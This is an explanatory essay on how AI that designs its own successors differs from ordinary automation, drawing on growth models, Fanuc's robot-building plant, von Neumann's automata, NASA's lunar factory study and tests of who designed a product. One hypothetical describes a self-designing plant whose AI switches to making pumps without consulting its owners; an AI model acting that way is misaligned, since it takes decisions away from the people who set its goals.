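# How AI that designs and builds its own successors differs from automation

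## What are automation, transformative AI and a successor?

Automation is the use of machines to carry out tasks that people used to do. Examples include power looms, dishwashers and payroll software, and people worked out in advance what each would do and how. Since the 1960s, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have described the possibility of machines that design the next generation of machines and perhaps build them as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an AI company that already hands a growing share of its development work to its own models. A machine that follows a plan and a machine that makes one both do something a person once did, so both can easily be called automation. Whether their economic effects differ depends on which part of the work the machine has taken over.

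### Direction, design and execution

Making almost anything involves three kinds of work. Direction is choosing the goal, the limits and the measure of success. Design is working out what to build and how, once someone has set the goal. Execution is carrying out that design.

Making an electric kettle involves direction, design and execution. The managers of an appliance company provide direction when they decide to sell a kettle that is quieter than its rivals, costs under £25 and passes the safety tests, and to call it a success if few customers return it. Engineers then design the kettle by working out the shape of the heating element, the thickness of the walls and the path the steam has to take to trip the switch. They also work out the order in which a factory should assemble the parts, which counts as design because somebody has to invent the method of production as well as the product.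 Workers and machines then execute the design by moulding the body, fitting the element, testing the switch and packing the box, following the engineers' finished drawings.

Moulding machines and robot arms execute plans that people made, which is automation in the narrow sense. If the managers instead gave their requirements to software that returned the drawings and the assembly sequence, a machine would have done the design and people would have kept only the direction, even if the kettles came out identical. If the software then decided that the company should sell water heaters instead of kettles, it would have taken over direction too.

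Whether an instruction counts as designing or as directing a design depends on the size of the job under discussion. A chief engineer who tells a junior colleague to keep a kettle's handle cool enough to hold is designing the kettle and directing the design of the handle. So we need to specify the object before we can say who designed it.

Anthropic describes a similar progression among its own staff. New employees get a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, they get a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. These levels closely match execution, design and direction, though not perfectly, since even a small repair usually involves working out how to do it. Anthropic says its models are still much worse than people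 at choosing goals.

### Automation as economists model it

Economists mostly describe automation at the level of the task. Making a product involves many tasks, each performed by either labour or capital (machines, buildings, software). Automation happens when capital takes over a task that labour used to perform. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the division of tasks between the two the task content of production. Automation displaces the people who did the task and reduces labour's share of value added. Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that the last 150 years of economic progress can be seen as automation, from steam and electricity through relays and transistors to semiconductors.

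The algebra is short. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the amount of each task that workers or machines perform. Output Y is then

Y = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ reflects how easily one task can stand in for another. It comes from the elasticity of substitution ε, which is the percentage by which buyers raise the relative quantity of an input when its relative price falls by 1 percent, and the conversion is ρ = (ε − 1)/ε. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, write out the version with two inputs, labour and capital, and the version with many tasks has the same shape. When ε is zero, nothing substitutes for anything else. Bicycle frames and wheels are like this, and so output depends entirely on whichever input is scarcest.

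Suppose ten workers make kettles in a factory, each doing one of ten tasks, and each can handle 100 kettles a day. Every kettle needs all ten tasks, so the factory makes 100 a day. If machines with capacity to spare take over five tasks and the company keeps all ten workers, two can work on each remaining task, and output doubles to 200. If machines take over nine tasks, all ten workers can work on the last one, and output reaches 1,000 but can't go higher until that task speeds up.

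The equation has no term for who planned the machines' work. Whether an engineer or a program wrote their instructions, the number of tasks that machines perform is the same, and so is Y. The omission is reasonable for Acemoglu and Restrepo's purpose, which was to explain changes in the demand for labour. It becomes a problem only when the difference between following a plan and making one matters.

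Economists tend to model design separately from the production of goods. Aghion and colleagues consider AI that produces goods and then AI that produces new ideas. Trammell and Korinek likewise separate AI that makes goods from AI that makes technology. On this approach, designing a kettle is one more task, and software that does it is one more case of automation. This gets closer to distinguishing automation from AI that builds its successors, but a list of the tasks that machines perform would not show that a better design program, unlike a better kettle, might go on to design an even better one.

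### Transformative AI

The standard definition of transformative AI, given in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which Karnofsky was writing, published a separate note to clarify how large a change it meant, because people also use phrases such as "transformative technologies" and "4th industrial revolution" for much smaller changes.

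Because the comparison left a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. First, it could do everything human scientists do, without human help, to develop a technology that then drives a transition of the required size. Second, it could perform, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Third, it could itself be the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. The first way involves design by machines, though they need not design AI. The second does not mention design, and a large enough workforce of machines following human plans might meet it. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but said that neither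 strictly implies the other.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the existing definitions too vague and proposed three levels. All of them require "practically irreversible change", a change that no motivated group could reverse with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. Narrowly transformative AI would have this effect on one domain, as nuclear weapons did on warfare. Transformative AI would have it on most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and one sign of it would be a general rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI would shift the measures of human progress and well-being, as farming and industrialisation did. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore matches their radical level, which is a much stronger claim than their level of the same name.

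*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a numerical threshold for transformative AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it as growth in total factor productivity of at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages, which is ambiguous because "at least 3" and "at least 5" are different tests. If the historical average were 1 percent a year, for illustration, the threshold would be between 3 and 5 percent, and productivity would double in roughly 14 to 23 years instead of 70.

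According to Trammell and Korinek, the industrial revolution raised global growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year. That is a far bigger multiple than a rise from 3 to 5 percent, but a similar increase in percentage points. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for output and the other for productivity.

The choice of productivity matters because adding machines does not by itself raise it. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs together, so it rises when an economy gets more out of the same labour and machines. In principle, a country could multiply its stock of unchanged robots and greatly increase its output without coming near the threshold.

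Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft of the agenda, mentions a much stricter test that others have proposed: output growth of 30 percent a year, about ten times the industrial-era average. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than three years. The same three economists also helped organise a statement warning that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in a vastly shorter time (Forbes, 2026).

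Transformative AI can also be defined by counting tasks. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) define it as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work, and they note that the field had not agreed on a threshold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see a problem with any such count, because machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people did in 1800. People then moved on to other work, which became the new baseline for the count.

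People also easily confuse what AI has done with what it could do. In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly perform. The median answer was 21.5 percent at the time and 60 percent ten years later. Those are estimates of ability, and people may keep doing a task for years after a machine could do it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also defines "transformative AI" by ability, as algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Designing AI is presumably one of those tasks, so such machines could design their successors. But they would meet the definition even if they never did, and regardless of who had designed them.

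That definition is an exception, because Karnofsky's comparison, the three levels and the productivity threshold all identify transformative AI by its effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in their draft that "transformative AI" is a term about outcomes, while "artificial general intelligence", AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, is a term about the technology.

### Successors

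A successor is a later system that takes over the work of the system that made it. It can be a copy or an improved version. Robots that assemble more robots from an unchanged design are making copies. Their factory could run without workers on the floor, but it would still depend on the people who designed the robot. In redesign, the existing robots also design the new ones.

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI system becomes "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Taken strictly, "recursive" also requires the successor to be better than the system that built it and able to repeat the process.

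The argument that such a process would escape human control of design is sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. This argument covers only design. It leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last and who or what would build it, and both questions matter a great deal.

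"Designs its own successors" describes how an AI system works, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on the economy and society. Either can be true without the other. A company's AI system might design all of its successors with little effect on the wider economy, because chips and electricity are short or because each version is only slightly better than the last. Machines designed by people might also spread through so many warehouses, offices and hospitals that growth passes every threshold above. Anyone who expects AI to be transformative because it will soon design itself therefore has to explain how self-design would change the economy and society. The fact that people still design AI is also not enough to show that it will fall short of transformative, because wide automation might be sufficient.

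## What does a factory where robots build robots show?

In January 1981, the Japanese company Fanuc opened a plant near Lake Yamanaka where industrial robots built other robots. People had designed the robots, the production line and the programs, so the plant made only copies. We can use this real case to ask what would change if machines did the engineers' work too.

### Fanuc's two attempts

The plant cost $38 million, and minicomputers controlled its robots. It ran unattended for one or two of its three daily shifts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that Fanuc expected to employ 100 supervisory staff and make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year. Within five years it hoped to make $300 million worth a year with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary machinery factory would need for that output.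 Annual output per person would have risen from $700,000 to $1.5 million.

Those were forecasts, and the plant failed commercially. Freitas and Merkle, citing Toth-Fejel, say it eventually shut down but not why. Fanuc revived the idea in April 1998. In the newer factory, one two-armed robot assembles the smaller robots. It locates the parts with 3D vision, and six force sensors help it correct for any that are slightly out of place. Another section, built around an automated warehouse, assembles the larger models.

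The failure is interesting because, according to a well-known argument, robot-made robots would more or less pay for themselves. They would make robots cheaper, cheaper robots would find more uses, and the extra demand would justify more automation, which would lower the price again. A Japanese government study of the mid-1970s listed "self-reproduction" among the goals for a factory in which ten people would replace about 750. One closure for unknown reasons can't refute the argument, but it does show that robots can build robots without starting the expected cycle of falling costs.

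Some of Fanuc's lines can now run unattended for up to 30 days, according to Industrial Automation India's *FANUC* (2026). People still handle system design, programming, preventive maintenance and high-level supervision. The article is promotional and calls the production "fully autonomous", so I would trust its list of human jobs more than its praise. There is little reason for a promotional article to exaggerate how much people still do.

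Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped* adds that the robots in Fanuc's factories repeat the same movements with little variation, and that people have to reprogram them whenever production changes. Most industrial robots have the same limitation. Every part has to reach the robot in the same place and at the same angle, and arranging this usually costs more than the robot. Fanuc's factories can run for a month with nobody present partly because the product stays the same.

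### The same robots with different planners

A hypothetical plant ships 1,000 robot arms a month, all of one model. We can keep that output fixed and change only how people and machines divide the planning. Then the supplier of a bearing in the arm's elbow goes out of business, and customers start asking for an arm that lifts 20 kilograms instead of 10.

1. **People design everything, and some work on the floor.** When the bearings run low, a worker notices the half-empty feeder and tells the buyer, who finds that the closest substitute is two millimetres wider. An engineer redraws the elbow to fit it, and a programmer changes the movement that presses the bearing into place. The managers decide whether to sell a stronger arm, and the engineers design it.

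2. **People design everything, and nobody works on the floor.** Sensors monitor the feeders and software reorders the parts. If the engineers listed a second supplier of the identical bearing, the software switches to it and nobody has to act. If the only substitute is two millimetres wider, the line stops until an engineer has redrawn the elbow. The stronger arm takes as long to develop as it did when the floor was full of people.

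3. **A program designs the next arm to a human brief.** The managers ask for an arm that lifts 20 kilograms, costs no more than the present one and stops safely when it touches a person. The program returns the drawings, and it can also redraw the elbow around the wider bearing. But people still design the production line, so they have to work out how to build the new arm and reprogram the robots. They also still develop the design program.

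4. **Machines design the arms, the factory and the AI that runs them.** People state only the aims and the limits. The AI redraws the elbow and changes the line to suit, or designs a machine that makes the bearings on site. It develops the stronger arm in the same way, and if its own design methods are too slow, it can design a better AI to replace itself. People have to act only when a change affects an aim or a limit, for example if the new bearing would push the cost above the maximum they set.

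In the last plant, how often people have to act depends on the goal they set. If they asked for 1,000 robot arms a month, they will have to decide what to do when nobody wants arms any more. If they asked for a good return on the factory, the AI could switch to making pumps without consulting them. The roboticist Hans Moravec reportedly expected robots to reach something like this stage by 2040, when they would design and build automated factories to make improved versions of themselves.

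In a month when no supplier fails and customers want the same things as before, all four plants ship the same 1,000 arms. Removing the workers mainly changes what each arm costs, though a visitor would notice the empty floor most. Having AI design the arm changes how quickly arms can improve. Having AI design the AI itself goes further, because the AI doing the design work can then improve too.

If engineers write rules for enough emergencies, a plant with no workers on the floor can probably handle routine trouble almost as well as one that designs itself, and most trouble in a factory is probably routine. But someone has to foresee each case to write a rule for it, and a rule for changing suppliers won't produce drawings for a stronger robot arm.

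Sorting production by who designs and who executes gives four combinations. People can provide the direction in all of them.

| | People execute | Machines execute |
|---|---|---|
| People design | Fitters assemble robots by hand from engineers' drawings | Fanuc's robots assemble robots from engineers' drawings |
| Machines design | AI works out the method and tells workers what to do | AI designs the robots and the line, and robots do the building |

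The plant where a program designs only the arm doesn't fit neatly into one cell, because people design the line and robots do most of the building.

### When AI plans and people do the manual work

AI that plans while people do the manual work is the reverse of Fanuc's arrangement. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought's research note on how fast physical production could grow, calls this "AI-directed human labour". Forethought expects it to be the first phase of that growth, before fully robotic factories, because it needs advances only in AI's thinking, and there is far more data on office work than on physical work.

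Workers in this phase might wear phones with cameras and microphones. AI systems would monitor each worker and give advice in real time, use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. The AI would direct workers in the sense of telling them what to do and how to do it. It could take over the design of the work while the owners still chose what the factory makes and what counts as success.

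Forethought estimates that physical output might rise about tenfold, rounded down from the product of three rough factors (2 × 3 × 2 = 12). The first is a doubling of individual workers' productivity, based on evidence that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker there. The second is a threefold gain from better-run organisations, based on evidence that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The third is a doubling of the number of manual workers as people leave office jobs that AI now does.

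Multiplying these figures probably counts some of the gain twice, because top firms do well partly by employing better workers. Top firms may also have better machines, which advice over a headset would not provide. The doubling of the manual workforce comes from moving people between jobs, so it would not show that AI had made anyone more productive. Forethought describes the note as rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. A gain of several times still seems possible on its assumptions, and even that would be a very large economic effect when people would still carry out all the work the machines designed.

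This gain would happen only once, however, because people can work only so efficiently and a factory can't manufacture more workers. After that, Forethought expects robots to take over the physical work, including the work of building more robots. It adds that a single robot probably won't be able to copy itself. Copying would take a whole set of factories, with some machines making parts for the machines that make other parts.

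### Von Neumann's stored description

Writers were discussing machines that make machines long before Fanuc. In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that large-scale industry gained a proper technical basis only when it began to build its machines with other machines. The English author Samuel Butler had already applied evolution to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863). *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) says that authors began applying evolution to machines almost as soon as Darwin's *The Origin of Species* appeared.

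In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has given up its machines to stop them from evolving. The fictional book that persuaded its people argues that machines already reproduce collectively, because particular machines make particular parts of a steam engine and assembling the parts is a separate stage. This is close to Forethought's point about sets of factories. But neither Marx nor Butler explained how a machine could contain its own design and pass it on.

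The mathematician John von Neumann worked out an answer in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a machine in a reservoir of about a dozen kinds of loose parts. The machine has three units. The constructor, A, can build any machine from a description. The copier, B, duplicates descriptions. The controller, C, makes the other two work in the right order.

Write φ(X) for the description of some machine X. If someone inserts φ(X), the controller has the constructor build X, has the copier duplicate φ(X), and puts the duplicate inside the new machine. X could be a pump or a lathe. It could also be the three units themselves, in which case the complete machine is

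(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

and it builds another machine exactly like itself, with the description included. The second machine can then do the same.

An old objection is that a machine containing a full description of itself would also need a description of that description, and so on forever. Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality* (2020) explains that von Neumann avoided this regress by using the same description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it.

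In a robot factory, the drawings and programs correspond to φ, and the robots correspond to the constructor. Copying a program is trivial, but the three units have no way to write a new description. Von Neumann noted that the constructor can build something larger and more complex than itself, but only because it receives correspondingly larger instructions. Likewise, a factory with no workers on the floor can build only what its engineers have described.

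He also argued, in lectures from 1949, that a machine needs some minimum number of parts before it can make others as complex as itself or more so. Machines below that threshold can make only simpler ones. The threshold reconciled the fact that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes with the fact that today's complex species descend from much simpler ones. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions, counting very simple parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. Arthur Burks edited the lectures and published them after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

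This threshold concerns what a machine can build from a suitable description. A machine could pass it without being able to write such a description, so passing it doesn't mean the machine can design better machines. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* interprets the threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection. Evolution is closer to redesign because it produces new descriptions, but it does so by accident rather than by design.

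Von Neumann showed how such an accident could happen. If the machine includes an extra unit, D, which does some other job, the description becomes φ(A + B + C + D). If a random error changes the part that describes D, the next machine will have a different unit, D′, and will pass it on. If the error is in the part that describes A, B or C, the next machine will probably be unable to reproduce. He treated whether such a line of machines would become more efficient as a separate question, which he thought no one could answer without a clearer definition of efficiency.

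So chance and selection can produce a new design without an engineer or a design program, given enough generations and failures. This works for bacteria, which need few resources and multiply quickly. It is much less attractive for factories, where each failed variant might cost millions of dollars. That is a practical reason why redesign in industry depends on something that can reject most bad ideas before anyone builds them.

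### What a factory has to supply for itself

Von Neumann's reservoir provides finished parts, and his first model ignores energy, but a real factory has to get both from somewhere. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 summer study for NASA, illustrates the problem with a row of robots that are complete except for one fuse each. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts working. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but nearly all the work of building the neighbour was done before it arrived.

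At the other extreme would be a machine that could copy itself from a cloud of mixed atoms. Fanuc's factory lies between them, because its robots can assemble robots only if they have the parts. Freitas and Merkle suggest that an automated IBM keyboard factory was arguably "partially self-replicating", since the computers that ran it had keyboards. If the standard is that loose, we learn very little from the fact that machines help to make their own kind.

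Engineers measure the difference by closure, the share of what a production system needs that it supplies itself. The NASA study separates closure into three kinds:

- Matter closure: the system can process materials in every way needed to build itself.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough energy, in the right forms.
- Information closure: it can command and control every process involved.

Each kind can be partial, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in iron ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100 percent closure in making and assembling car parts. This closure applied only to the product, since the cars could not build another River Rouge.

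The NASA study also examines whether a factory can make all its parts, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. A factory that can make all its own parts might still take a century to build a second factory. *Are self replicating machines feasible* stresses that full closure covers the tools as well as the parts, since a factory that can make a gear but not the cutter that shapes it will stop when the cutter wears out.

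Filling a gap can open another, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with 100 kinds of part, and that making each of them requires, on average, r further kinds that the factory does not yet have. The total is then

100 + 100r + 100r² + … = 100 / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. If r is 0.5, the factory needs 200 kinds of part in the end. If r is 0.9, it needs 1,000. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends and full closure is impossible. An economy run by people must have solved this, as Freitas and Merkle point out, because the factories of the United States collectively produce everything that goes into new factories.

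That example also shows that we can infer little from closure about who is in charge. Freitas and Merkle call a manufacturing economy self-replicating if it produces all of its own structure, even if people control it. Such an economy might have complete matter and energy closure while people write every plan and operate every machine.

Information closure requires a system to control its own construction, which it can do using a plan that somebody else wrote. Freitas and Merkle cite the computer virus as evidence that complete information closure is possible. A virus copies itself from machine to machine without help, but a person wrote it. A robot factory could likewise reach 100 percent closure of every kind and go on producing the same robot indefinitely, without being able to design a better one.

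### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study applied these ideas to a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. Each starting package, or seed, would weigh 100 tons and produce another 100 tons of its own components in a working year. The team chose both numbers as trial values. It picked 100 tons partly because that was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. Its estimates for the separate subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tons, which the team took as tentative evidence that the idea was feasible.

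After landing, mining robots would level the ground and paving robots would melt the soil into slabs of basalt. A chemical section would extract the elements, a fabrication section would turn them into parts, and an assembly section would put the parts together, all under a canopy of solar cells. The finished seed would be a disc 120 metres across. Freitas and Merkle call this the factory model of replication, in which a population of specialised machines grows together. They contrast it with a single unit that makes a complete copy of itself.

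The first working year would go on setting up. After that, if every seed built one more each year, the number of seeds N after T working years would follow from

T = 1 + log₂ N

so that there would be 2 seeds after two years, 4 after three and 1,024 after eleven. Those 1,024 seeds could produce about 102,000 tons a year. The study's schedule allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the long lunar night, so this would take 22 years on the calendar. If the seeds shared the work on each new one instead of building separately, growth would be faster, because every new seed would start helping sooner.

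All this assumes that the factory needs nothing from Earth. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that factories could reach 90 to 96 percent closure, but those factories did not copy themselves. Engineers call the remaining 4 to 10 percent "vitamin parts". These are items such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make. If those percentages applied to the lunar seed, each copy would need 4 to 10 tons of imports. Growing from one seed to 1,024 would take about 4,100 to 10,200 tons of imports, or the cargo of roughly 160 to 410 Apollo missions.

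Measuring self-sufficiency by mass also understates how much the factory depends on outside suppliers. A factory that makes 96 percent of itself by weight may still import every chip that controls it, and it can't run without them. Chips are usually the last thing anyone proposes to make on site, because the equipment weighs tons and each chip weighs almost nothing. However good the factory's robots were, its chip supplier could stop its growth by withholding chips.

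Under the team's proposal, people would take part in redesigning the factory. Later seeds "need not be exact copies of the original", but the improvements would come "by remote design and control" to reflect changing human requirements. The study also mentioned a proposed computer architecture that might automate design as well as fabrication and repair. The factory could replicate under any of the arrangements the study considered, which also included workers on Earth operating all of it by remote control, workers on Earth supervising a computer that handled routine work, and even people living inside.

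The study's calculations for raw materials show most clearly how much difference design can make. The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as US industry would need 2,984 kilograms to obtain everything it required, mainly because some elements are extremely rare in lunar soil. The team's preliminary design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. Both factories could reach more than 90 percent closure with 14 kilograms or less, so most of the soil would be processed to obtain the last few percent.

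The study concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might be cheaper than making it. For a factory that had to manage without imports, it recommended matching the design closely to the local soil. Later work has kept to this approach. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024), for example, starts from a list of materials available on site and treats closure as a limit on the design of a lunar machine. Copying alone would never bring the figure down from 2,984 kilograms to 45, because every copy would need the same 84 elements as the original. A person or a machine has to work out how to build the factory from fewer elements.

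## How can one tell who did the designing?

A company builds a robot arm for £10,000. Its managers tell an AI system to "make the next robot 20% cheaper" and give no other instructions. The AI finds that the elbow is the most expensive joint. It merges the elbow's two castings into one, replaces a steel gear with a moulded plastic one, and changes the order of assembly so that the factory's robots can fit the motor before they close the casing. An engineer signs the drawings, and the factory builds the new arm for £8,000.

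Most people would probably say that the AI designed the cheaper arm, though the managers set the target and the engineer could have refused. At least five tests can help us decide who did the designing. Most were devised to answer other questions, such as who owns a drug patent or which software a law covers, and each gives the wrong answer in some cases when we use it for this one.

### Who supplied the method

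The simplest test is to ask who worked out how to do the job. Anthropic's three levels of staff work, which range from making a specified repair to choosing what to build, are based on this test. In engineering, the company says, "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method". By this test the AI designed the arm, because the managers asked for a saving but didn't say how to achieve it.

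This is hard to tell because the answer depends on how large a job one considers. A 20 percent price cut can be the goal of one job and also the managers' method for a larger one, winning customers. Even an ordinary welding robot in a factory works out some details for itself, though nobody would say that it designed the weld. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) points out that engineers may not prescribe a welding robot's exact motor commands, because the robot corrects its movements using sensor feedback.

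According to their textbook, engineers in classical automation anticipate the variations that a machine will meet and build in the responses, whereas an autonomous robot has to work out new courses of action. This suggests that it is better to ask whether anyone had foreseen the answer. Suppose the company's engineers had given the AI a list of 50 approved savings, and it had picked enough of them to reach 20 percent. The managers' brief would be the same, but most of the method would have come from the engineers. So to tell who did the designing, we also need to know what people gave the machine besides the brief.

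In practice, an engineer may give instructions as the work proceeds rather than in one brief. When designing an elbow, for example, the engineer might reject three of the AI's proposals, suggest making the part as a single casting, and leave the AI to find a shape that is strong enough. A record of the exchange would show who suggested what, but it is fairest to say that they designed the elbow together.

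### Levels of automation

Engineers have graded how people and machines divide work since 1978, when *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank) set out a ten-level scale. At level 1, a person does everything. At level 4, the computer proposes a decision and the person is free to choose another. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the computer's decision before it acts. At level 10, the computer decides and acts alone.

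Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the idea by dividing a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A machine can be at a different level in each. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* uses the ten-point scale to grade separately how farm robots decide and how they act.

In the robot company, the AI gathers the suppliers' prices and works out which parts cost most, with little help from anyone. An engineer then approves or refuses its drawings before they go to the factory, which puts the decision near level 4. The factory robots build the arm at about level 10. If the drawings went to the factory at midnight unless the engineer objected, the decision would move to level 6.

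That move would change who makes the final decision, but not who drew the elbow. None of the four functions covers generating the options, so an AI that picks the best of three human drawings can score the same as one that made the drawing itself. Fanuc's robots, which build copies for 30 days with nobody present, would score close to 10 for implementation even though they design nothing. An AI that designs an entire arm and then waits for a person to approve it scores about 4 for its decision. Using the level to measure designing would therefore wrongly rank the robots above the AI.

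Newer scales for AI agents come closer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of graded levels from Sheridan and Verplank to the present, and adopts five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. These describe the role of the user:

- An operator makes the long-term plan and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit the plan or take over.
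- A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and acts.
- An approver steps in only for specified risky decisions.
- An observer can only watch.

The first three roles differ in who does the planning, so they help show who did the designing. The engineer in the example is roughly an approver.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from what the agent is able to do. Their example is one agent with the same tools and the same request at every level of autonomy. An AI capable of designing the whole arm might therefore work as an engineer's assistant in one company and almost unsupervised in another. The level describes how a company has set the system up, but it doesn't guarantee that a person is involved, because their definition allows the user to be another AI.

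Even at the highest level of automation, people can still decide what a system is meant to do. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021) explains that the US Society of Automotive Engineers avoided the word "autonomous" in its levels for self-driving vehicles. A fully automated car still obeys its users' commands, such as where to go.

### The removal test

Another approach is to imagine taking the people away and seeing what happens to output. Ajeya Cotra sets out this removal test on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If H is the loss from removing all the people in a sector, and M is the loss from removing all the machines, then

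H = 1 − (output without people ÷ normal output)

M = 1 − (output without machines ÷ normal output)

Cotra defines three milestones. Adequacy is when H first falls below 100 percent, which means the AI systems can produce a little without people. Parity is when M is greater than H, so losing the AI systems would do more damage than losing the people. Supremacy is when H is negative, which means output would rise if the people left.

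The two losses need not add up to 100 percent. Cotra argues that if everyone stopped farming, the tractors would sit still and H would be 100 percent, as it would have been in the year 1000. If people had to farm without modern machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. The total would then be more than 190 percent, because tractors and drivers each produce little or nothing without the other.

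We can see the same thing in the output equation from the first section, with one unit of labour and one unit of machinery. If the two are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), output is 2 and removing either leaves 1, so the losses are 50 percent each and do add up to 100. If ρ is 0.5, output is 4 and removing either still leaves 1, so each loss is 75 percent and the total is 150. If ρ is negative, removing either one stops production, and the total is 200. So if a company would lose 90 percent of its output without AI, we can't conclude that its staff do only 10 percent of the work.

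This equation can't represent supremacy, because in it an extra worker never reduces output. Supremacy is possible only if people hinder the work or cost more than they contribute. Cotra's example is chess, where a person helping a computer can draw against another computer, but only by accepting every move their own computer suggests.

When we apply the test to the cheaper arm, it makes more sense to count improvement as output, as Cotra does for AI research, than to count arms per month. The factory would keep making arms for some time without its engineers, as Fanuc's would, even if those engineers had designed everything in it. Cotra's milestone for full automation of AI research is that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent. Suppose the robot company usually cuts its costs by 20 percent a year and would manage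 16 percent without the engineers. Its progress would slow by a fifth, which is within that threshold.

This is a useful way for the managers to learn how much they depend on their engineers, but it doesn't quite show who did the designing. If the engineers could have found the same savings just as quickly, removing the AI would not reduce or delay the savings, even though the AI designed the elbow. Cutting off the electricity would stop the work completely, but the power station didn't design anything. Even with the engineers gone, the AI would still use the drawings, parts catalogues and test programs they had made.

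No company is likely to run the experiment, either. Cotra expects that we won't easily notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because nobody would bother to hand research over to systems that could barely do it.

### Conception in patent law

Patent courts were deciding who invented what long before anyone graded AI. US law separates conception, the mental part of inventing, from reduction to practice, which includes finding out that the invention works. The US patent office still relies on the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a case about the AIDS drug AZT.

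In October 1984, a scientist at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome selected AZT and several other compounds for tests against two mouse viruses, and AZT did well. On 4 February 1985, the company sent a sample, identified only as Compound S, to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where scientists could test it against live HIV in human cells. By 6 February, the company had drafted a patent application for treating HIV with AZT, including the doses. The NIH scientists found the sample active against HIV. Two makers of generic drugs later argued that these scientists were co-inventors, because nobody had known that AZT worked against HIV until their test.

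For five of the six patents, the court disagreed. An inventor needs "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", and a general goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea is complete when only ordinary skill is needed to carry it out, without extensive research or experiment. The inventor does not have to know that the idea will work. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had started with the general goal of treating AIDS, but by the time of the draft they could name the compound and say how to prepare it and how much to give. The court accepted that the NIH scientists had used considerable skill and were more than a "pair of hands", but they were still confirming an idea that other people had already completed.

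The managers who asked for a cheaper robot had no such idea. A goal doesn't count because a patent gives rights over a definite thing, and someone with only a goal can't yet say what that thing is. In an earlier case that the Federal Circuit cites, the court found no conception of a chemical compound that the supposed inventor could identify only by its biological activity. Similarly, "20% cheaper" identifies the next robot only by an effect it must have.

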